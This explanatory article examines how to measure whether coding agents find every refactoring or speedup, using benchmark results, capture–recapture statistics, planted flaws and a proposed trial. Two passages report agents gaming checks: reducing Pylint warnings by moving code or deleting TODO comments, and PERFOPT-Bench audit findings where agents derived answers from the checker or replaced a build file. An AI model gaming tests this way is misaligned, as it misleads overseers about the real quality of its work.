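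LogicStar's *CodeTaste* leaderboard still covers only GPT-5.2 and models of roughly that generation, so it is unclear how much better current agents are at finding such flaws. Newer models have become better at carrying out a refactoring that someone else has chosen. On 30 tasks picked at random from the 70 in Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* refactoring benchmark, the scores of successive Claude Opus models rose from under 20% to 45% in eight months. On all 70, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6% and the newer Claude Fable 5 scored 54.8%. A common failure was to move code into a new shared module but leave the old copy in place, which makes duplication worse.

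Agents can also leave large refactorings unfinished. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains precise specifications for 170 refactorings in seven languages, and the best agent completed 41.2% of them. Failed attempts typically changed fewer files than the refactoring required.

### What agents change in real projects

Much of the refactoring that agents do in real projects is local tidying. In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 3,907 commits in which agents had set out to refactor Java code. The most common operations were renaming a variable (7.6%) and changing a variable's type (6.8%).

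Just over half of the operations were "high-level", about the same share as for human developers. This category covers any change to the signature of a class, method or field, including renaming a method, so it isn't limited to architectural changes. Moving a class was among the most common high-level operations, at 5.3% of the total, but five commits accounted for about a third of those moves.

The agents seldom aimed to improve the design. Removing duplication was the main purpose of 1.1% of their commits and making code reusable of 4.6%, compared with 13.7% and 12.9% for people. The comparison is loose because the human figures come from a survey of Microsoft developers, while a language model inferred the agents' purposes from their commits. The typical commit left the number of design smells unchanged. Changes to both the interface and the body of the code made classes smaller, by about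 15 lines at the median, but some of that code had moved to new classes.

*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026), a study of 438 pull requests, supports the same conclusion. It used a machine-learning tool to judge whether each commit improved the code, and found better maintainability in 14.9% of commits and better modularity, meaning a cleaner division into parts, in 9.5%. The tool agrees with human judges about 84% of the time, so small differences mean little.

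They also counted the warnings from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for likely problems. Fewer warnings did not always mean better code. In the 100 cases with the largest reductions, the most common reason was that the agent had deleted code, which could be a sensible clean-up or the loss of something useful. Some agents moved the code that caused the warnings to another file, and a few just deleted the "TODO" comment that had triggered the warning.

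Maintainers still merged 73.5% of these pull requests, and over half of the merged ones with usable Pylint results had introduced at least one new warning. Maintainers usually gave no reason for closing a request without merging it, though a few said they had only been trying out the agent. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on a manual inspection of 717 pull requests, warns that such outcomes reflect a project's way of working as well as the agent's ability. A maintainer can also merge a harmless renaming in seconds without thinking it improves the design much.

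Both sets of pull requests come from the same collection, and OpenAI's Codex, as it was in 2025, wrote most of them. They also show what people asked agents to do, which may be less than the agents could have done.

### When a speedup makes the design worse

So far, speed and design have looked like separate goals, but an agent can often improve one at the expense of the other. Here is a shopping basket that works out its total, first simply and then with a cache:

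```python
# simple: adds up the prices every time
def total(self):
    return sum(item.price for item in self.items)

# faster: remembers the answer
def total(self):
    if self._total is None:
        self._total = sum(item.price for item in self.items)
    return self._total
```

If a page reads the total fifty times, the second version does the addition once. But every piece of code that adds an item, removes one or changes a price must now reset `_total` to `None`. A developer who adds discounts a year later without knowing this will charge customers the old price. The benchmark shows the speedup immediately but can't show a bug that a later change will introduce, perhaps in a different file.

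Several SlopCodeBench problems include this difficulty. In one, the agent builds a system that runs tasks in order, then adds a cache with two ways of deciding when a stored result is out of date, and then must let individual tasks override the cache's settings. Concerns about future changes may also partly explain why Google's reviewers turned down four of the six speedups the agent proposed for ADK.

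Sending all changes to the basket through one method can make the cache much safer, because only that method has to reset the total. A team might therefore want its agent to make this design improvement first, even though it saves no time by itself.

But some conflicts remain, and then no version of the code contains every improvement. A team that wants the fastest basket and a team that wants the simplest one would each undo the other's work. An agent can't resolve that by searching longer, so someone has to tell it how much complexity to accept for a given speedup.

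### What "every design improvement" could mean

Once a team has written down what it wants, the claim becomes much clearer. Suppose it sets three rules:

- No function has a cyclomatic complexity above 10.
- The billing code never imports anything from the website code.
- No two functions do the same job.

A simple program can list every violation of the first two rules, so an agent has found them all when the list is empty. The third rule is harder to check. A tool can find copied text, but two functions can do the same job in different ways, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can detect this in every case. A team could establish only that further searching, by people or other agents, turned up nothing. The rules can also conflict, since merging two functions may push the result above a complexity of 10, so the team has to say which rule takes priority.

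Experts can also turn less mechanical judgements into criteria. In one task from Scale AI, the agent must move the code that deletes a customer's web domain into its own function. The criteria include whether the old code now calls the new function and whether four unused imports are gone. For FrontierCode, a Cognition benchmark described on Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, maintainers write down what would make a patch good enough to merge. But these criteria are for judging solutions to a task somebody has already chosen. An agent looking for improvements across a codebase needs criteria that also apply to code nobody has singled out.

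A team could instead start by listing the changes it expects to make, such as adding a second currency or a new payment provider. A refactoring would count as an improvement if it reduced the work needed for those changes by more than an agreed amount, and an agent would have found every design improvement if no such refactoring remained. This standard comes closest to the reason people care about design, but it depends on how well the team predicts the changes. If the shop's next big change turns out to be subscriptions, which weren't on the list, a codebase that met the standard may still need a redesign.

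## What a test of completeness would look like

Once a team has agreed what counts as an improvement, it can check for any its agent missed by letting someone else continue after the agent stops. In a small experiment for *PERFOPT-Bench* (July 2026), an agent worked on a slow C program until it stopped, then wrote down what it had tried, what had worked and why it had stopped. A fresh session then continued from the improved program and these notes. In all eight sequences, the second session made the program faster, by a factor of 1.02 to 2.48.

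In the sequence with the largest gain, GPT-5.5 stopped after making a key-value store (a simple kind of database) 1.57 times faster. Claude Opus 4.7 took over and raised the speedup to 3.90 times. A new session with the same model also helped on a machine-learning program, where Opus 4.7 first stopped at 9.60 times and a second session reached 17.14 times.

The researchers did not test a longer first session, or a fresh session without the notes, so it is unclear what caused the gains. Whatever the cause, the first session stopped while there were still improvements to find, unless the measurements were wrong. Noise might explain a gain of 2%, but it is unlikely to explain one of 148%.

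The main experiment in *PERFOPT-Bench* compared seven combinations of model and agent framework on 12 programs, and no combination did best on more than four. Opus 4.7 made a text-processing program 23.5 times faster in the OpenCode framework but only 1.04 times faster in Claude Code. On the machine-learning program, it did better in Claude Code, with a speedup of 13.0 times compared with 5.0 in OpenCode. Among the combinations with a valid result for every program, GPT-5.5 in Codex had the highest geometric-mean speedup, at 8.2 times. The geometric mean of the best results for each program was 11.4, so even GPT-5.5 in Codex missed substantial improvements that other combinations found.

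Each combination had only one attempt per program, though, so choosing the best of seven results favors lucky runs. Opus 4.7 in Claude Code made the key-value store 23.2 times faster in the main experiment, but only 1.65 and 2.39 times faster in its first sessions of the continuation experiment. If the set-ups were the same, luck may matter as much as the choice of framework. The programs also had more room for improvement than mature code, because the researchers had deliberately added bottlenecks to adapted open-source software.

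An audit found that seven results came from benchmark shortcuts, six by GPT-5.5 and one by Kimi K2.6. Several of the programs derived the expected answers from the benchmark's checking method. Another appeared 110 times faster because the agent had replaced a file that the build produces. When the researchers tightened the rules and reran the tasks, Kimi's program, which solves systems of equations, was no faster than the original. But the audit concentrated on implausibly large speedups, and a single expert judged the suspicious cases, so shortcuts that produced smaller speedups may have gone unnoticed.

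Newer models also miss improvements that other models find. In November 2026, *Accelerate Bench* gave 16 agents eight hours on each of 32 scientific programs and tested the resulting programs on inputs the agents had not seen. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cut running time by an average of 67.4%, and GPT-6 Astra by 47.2%, with incorrect programs counted as saving no time.

### What counts as one improvement

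Results like these show that an agent missed something, but not how much. To estimate that, a team needs a rule for counting improvements, and they can be hard to count.

*Accelerate Bench* gives the example of two changes an agent made to QiboTN, a program that simulates quantum circuits. The first loads some large libraries only when needed, and the second sends more circuits to a fast simulator that doesn't need those libraries. Alone, the first change made the program run 1.01 times as fast. With the second change already in place, it made the program about 6.4 times faster, and the two together made it about 9.6 times faster than with neither.

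A referee could count this as one improvement or two. An agent that tried the delayed loading first, saw a gain of 1% and reverted it would have lost most of a ninefold speedup. Referees therefore have to test changes both separately and together, and they should compare total running times as well as the number of improvements found.

The count also needs a minimum size. Without one, the list may never end, because someone can always look for a change worth 0.001%. A minimum limits how many improvements can follow one another. For example, memory bandwidth limits the Umbra database engine to a speedup of about 1.9 on one benchmark. If every improvement must cut the remaining running time by at least 1%, *k* of them in a row cut it to at most 0.99^k of the original. Since the running time can't fall below 1/1.9 of the original, *k* can be at most 63.

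### Estimating misses from the overlap between searches

In a method called capture–recapture, biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. If most do, the lake probably contains few others. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the method's use in software inspection to 1992, when researchers began using it to estimate how many faults reviewers had missed.

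Suppose one search of a codebase finds 23 improvements and a second, independent search finds 20, of which 10 were also in the first. The second search found 10 of the 23 improvements that the first had shown to exist, so its recall is about 10/23. If its 20 finds are that share of the total, the total is 20 ÷ (10/23) = 46. In general,

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each search found and m is the number they have in common. Together the searches found 23 + 20 − 10 = 33 improvements, so they missed about 13.

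These numbers are small, so the total is very uncertain. A standard approximation gives it a 95% confidence interval of roughly 32 to 58. The searches found 33 improvements, so they may have missed anywhere from none to about 25.

The bigger problem is that the formula assumes independent searches and equally findable improvements. Two agents built on similar models will both tend to find the easy improvements and miss the hard ones. Suppose a codebase has 50 easy improvements, each of which a search finds with a probability of 80%, and 50 hard ones, each with a probability of 20%. On average:

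- Each search finds 40 easy and 10 hard improvements, or 50 in total.
- The two searches share 32 easy and 2 hard ones, or 34.
- The formula estimates a total of 50 × 50 / 34 ≈ 74.
- The searches have found 66 different improvements, so the team thinks they missed about 8. They actually missed 34.

Agents that look for bugs already show this problem. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 20 open-source projects and compared the agents' reports with 2,457 bugs that maintainers later fixed. Among bugs of the same type, the median overlap between runs of GPT-5.6 Luna was 6.3 times those runs' overlap with the maintainers' fixes. Different models also tended to find and miss the same bugs. If none of nine Luna runs found a bug that maintainers later fixed, another model had a 5% chance of finding it. If all nine found it, the chance was 87%.

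Their figures make it possible to try the formula with both kinds of list. A Luna run reported 2,774 bugs on average, and a second run repeated about 57% of them. Comparing two runs therefore gives an estimate of

2,774 / 0.57 ≈ 4,900 bugs.

But Luna found only 7.6% of the maintainers' 2,457 bugs, or about 187. Comparing a Luna run with the maintainers' list gives

2,774 × 2,457 / 187 ≈ 36,000 bugs.

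The first estimate is too low, because Luna's list and the maintainers' list together contain over 5,000 different reports. The second may be too high, because agents and maintainers may tend to notice different bugs, which would make their lists overlap less than independent lists. Some of Luna's reports are also false alarms, which affects both calculations. A team that compared only two runs of the same model would not know that its estimate might be several times too small.

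Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the same statistics where the true total was known. The task was to estimate how many actions by AI agents had occurred, including those missing from every log. Two of the logs lost records in the same outages, and the 95% interval calculated from them contained the true number in only 10 of 277 test runs. The same formula did so in 250 runs when it compared the logs with a record of another kind, the state in which the agents had left the system. A wider interval that allowed for the outages succeeded in 269. (Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults.)

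Performance engineers who start from users' complaints and production profiles might produce a different kind of list of optimisations to compare with the agent's. Another leading model would be a less reliable source for that list. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies.

More searches help too. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001), Briand, El-Emam and colleagues tried several versions of the method on requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates tended to be too low. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also reported underestimates.

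Briand and colleagues recommend an estimator called the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it is

N ≈ D + f₁ × (k − 1) / k,

where *k* searches found D different improvements and f₁ of those turned up in only one search. If four searches find 40 improvements, 12 of them only once, the estimate is 40 + 12 × 3/4 = 49. Even this estimate can't account for improvements that no searcher in the group would ever think of.

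### Planting flaws to see whether the agent finds them

A team can test an agent without guessing how many improvements the codebase contains. It can deliberately slow the code down, record each change, and count how many the agent reverses. If the agent misses any, its recall is incomplete. Even if it finds them all, it may still miss other flaws of the same kind.

Suppose the agent misses a share *q* of all such flaws. Its chance of finding all *k* planted ones is then (1 − q)^k. The 95% upper bound on *q* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

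(1 − q)^k = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/k,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An agent that finds all 30 planted flaws may therefore still miss about 10% of flaws like them. To show a recall of at least 99%, it has to find about 300 without missing one. If it misses one, the team needs about 470 to support the same conclusion.

This calculation also assumes that the flaws are independent. Three hundred versions of the same mistake mostly test whether the agent recognises that mistake, so a team needs many different kinds of flaw.

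Current agents seem to be far from 99%. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) planted slowdowns in seven applications made of microservices, small programs that communicate over a network. A typical slowdown replaced a single request between two services with many small ones. Across 65 slowed-down versions, the best of nine combinations of model and framework recovered an average of 42.0% of the lost speed. The models were GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and stronger ones may do better.

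In nearly half of the runs that scored zero, the agent's changes were correct and within the rules but made the application no faster. One agent examined the planted flaw, a lock that made users wait for one another while the program read five stored values, but left it in place, noting, "The 5 individual gets are cheap." Each read was fast, but with many users at once, the lock made the application 141 times slower. Giving one combination a profiling tool raised its score from 39.4% to 47.7%, although the researchers ran that version only once.

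Planted flaws can look realistic. When Zhang and colleagues showed reviewers 12 planted flaws and 12 from real projects, the reviewers correctly identified the source 47.2% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Even realistic planted flaws may be easier to find than the natural ones left in a mature codebase. Whoever plants a flaw has to know about it, so it usually follows a recognised pattern. The natural flaws left in a well-tuned program are ones that experts have overlooked, often for years. The planted flaws in the microservices benchmark also had to slow the application by at least 20%, while many improvements to mature code gain only a few per cent. If the project is public, a model may also remember the original code and restore it. Briand and colleagues cite an argument from the 1980s that planted defects made estimates of software reliability inaccurate because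 they were much easier to find than natural ones.

The evidence is mixed. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that artificial security flaws were harder for language models to fix than real ones. Fixes for the real flaws may have been in the models' training data, and fixing a known flaw is a different task from finding one. Still, a team should check how hard its planted flaws are by asking experts to find them too.

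A team also shouldn't put all 300 flaws into one copy of the code. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), the model Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of security flaws when each file contained one, but only 39% when each contained nine. The model is old, but an agent may still find a few flaws and stop. Large planted slowdowns may also distract it from the small natural ones. Ten copies with 30 well-separated flaws each would be a fairer test, and the team should keep an untouched copy for the search for real improvements.

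### Waiting for later discoveries

The third way to learn what an agent missed is to record what people and newer models find later. Unlike planted flaws, these discoveries are naturally occurring improvements that somebody overlooked.

Paina and colleagues used this approach for bugs. They took each project as it stood on 1 January 2025 and searched the next 18 months of changes for bugs that were already in that version. Then they asked agents to audit it. The best run found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed, and no more than 8.1% of any model's reports matched one of those bugs. Most of the other reports were still correct. A panel of models confirmed 84% of those it checked, and a human grader agreed with 93% of the panel's verdicts in a sample.

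A similar study of speedups could count a later change as a miss only if the slow code already existed when the agent stopped and the method behind the change was already known. It is difficult to decide what already existed even for bugs. Paina and colleagues checked 100 entries in their list by hand and rejected 12.

The wait also has to be long. From the rate at which fixes arrived, they estimate that maintainers will fix 5,200 to 5,900 of the old bugs within five years and 7,200 to 9,400 within ten. By that estimate, the first 18 months revealed between a quarter and a half of them.

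Later discoveries can only show that an agent missed something. If none appear, the agent may have found everything, or nobody may have looked. The record should therefore include unsuccessful searches, with the time and money spent on each.

### A trial on a real system

A decisive trial would compare a real system before and after an agent has worked on it, then give other searchers a good chance to find what the agent missed. It could work as follows:

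1. **Freeze the system.** The organisers fix the version of the code, the compiler, the hardware and the date up to which published methods count. The agent can't see later versions of the project.
2. **Declare the workloads and costs.** They publish typical workloads and how much weight each carries. They also state what a speedup may cost, for example at most 10% more memory, no workload more than 2% slower and no change to the public interface. The project's maintainers agree in advance how much extra complexity they would accept. An improvement has to cut the weighted running time by at least 1%.
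3. **Hold some workloads back.** A separate group prepares workloads with data of other sizes, orders and distributions. Nobody uses them until the final measurement.
4. **Search in parallel.** The agent makes five independent attempts. Two expert teams start from the same frozen code and can't see the agent's work or each other's. Each team, and each attempt by the agent, has the same fixed budget for wages, model usage and machine time.
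5. **Measure independently.** Referees rebuild every version and time the old and new code in alternation, with enough repetitions to detect a change of 1%. They run the project's tests and compare the outputs on many new inputs. They also test the main changes separately and in combination.
6. **Search again.** The expert teams, and an agent based on a different model, receive the first agent's best version and the same budget again. Their task is to make it faster under the same rules.
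7. **Keep watching.** For at least 18 months, the referees record new speedups and test whether they would have worked on the first agent's final version.

The first agent should receive the best set-up available, or its failure will be hard to interpret. When Paina and colleagues asked agents to audit a whole project in one session, the agents found under 1% of the maintainers' bugs. Splitting each project into small sets of files and auditing each set in its own session raised this share roughly tenfold. An agent asked to speed up a large codebase may need its work divided in a similar way.

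A trial can show only what an agent finds for a given amount of money. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found 11.4% of the bugs for $276 and 20.8% for $1,185, with different effort settings. The organisers should save the agent's best version of the code at several points, so that readers can see whether the agent was still finding improvements when the money ran out.

Five attempts are necessary because a single one may be unusually good or bad. *Accelerate Bench* repeated its whole test for only two agents, and the standard deviation of the average time saved across runs was 2.5 percentage points for one and 4.4 for the other. Results for a single program can vary far more. If the organisers use the best of the five versions in the second round, they should count the cost of all five attempts.

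The trial needs two expert teams because experts also miss things, and a second team shows how much experts normally agree. If one team finds 20 improvements and the other finds only 12 of those, then finding 13 of them would not be a good reason to rate an agent below an expert. The experts should probably be free to use coding agents, since many engineers now work that way, but at least one team should begin with its own analysis so that its blind spots differ from the agent's.

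Planted flaws can also be used in the second round to measure how often searchers miss an improvement. The organisers can plant some in separate copies of the first agent's final version. If a team finds 80% of them but nothing in the untouched copy, there are probably few improvements left that are equally easy to find, though there could still be harder ones. If two equally easy improvements remained, the team would miss both only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time.

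### What each result would mean

The organisers should decide before the trial which results would count for and against each of the four readings of the claim. For one codebase, the rules could look like this:

| Reading | Evidence against | Evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: the agent finds some improvements | None of the five attempts produces a speedup of 1% that passes the checks | One change gives such a speedup on the held-out workloads |
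| Expert parity: it finds what an expert would | It finds clearly fewer of one team's improvements than the other team does | It finds at least as many of each team's improvements as the other team does |
| Exhaustion: nobody finds more | Anyone speeds up the agent's final version by at least 1% in the second round | No one does, although every searcher finds most of the planted flaws |
| Completeness: it finds every improvement | Anyone, at any time, finds an improvement it missed that relies on methods known at the start | The running time matches a proven minimum for the declared workloads |

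Five failed attempts would show that the agent is a poor investment for that codebase at that budget, but they would not prove that no improvement exists, because a sixth attempt might find one.

For expert parity, the agent should also get credit for a different change that makes an expert's improvement unnecessary. For example, if an expert speeds up a function and the agent removes the need to call it, the agent hasn't missed the expert's improvement. Total speedup also matters. Most teams would prefer the agent's version if it ran twice as fast as the experts' version, even if the agent found only half of their improvements and so didn't show parity as this table defines it.

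If nobody finds a speedup in the second round, that is evidence that none remain, but its strength depends on how skilled and varied the searchers were. A failed search by engineers with a good record on similar code would be much stronger evidence than one by three copies of the first agent.

Most real programs have no proven minimum, so the best available evidence of completeness would usually be agreement among several results: a second round that finds nothing, no later discoveries despite serious searching, and a low capture–recapture estimate of what remains, based on searchers who work differently. This would justify saying that little probably remains, but it would not show that the agent had found everything.

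Passing the test for exhaustion on one codebase also doesn't show that an agent would pass on the next. Testing it on 30 codebases chosen at random from a larger group would be very expensive, and even if it passed on all of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in that group would still be about 10%, by the same calculation as for planted flaws.

A team that only wants to know whether its own agent has finished can start with the second round, which takes one extra search. The team gives the agent's final version to an engineer or a different model, with the same tests and workloads, and sees whether they can make the program faster. If they can, the agent stopped too soon.
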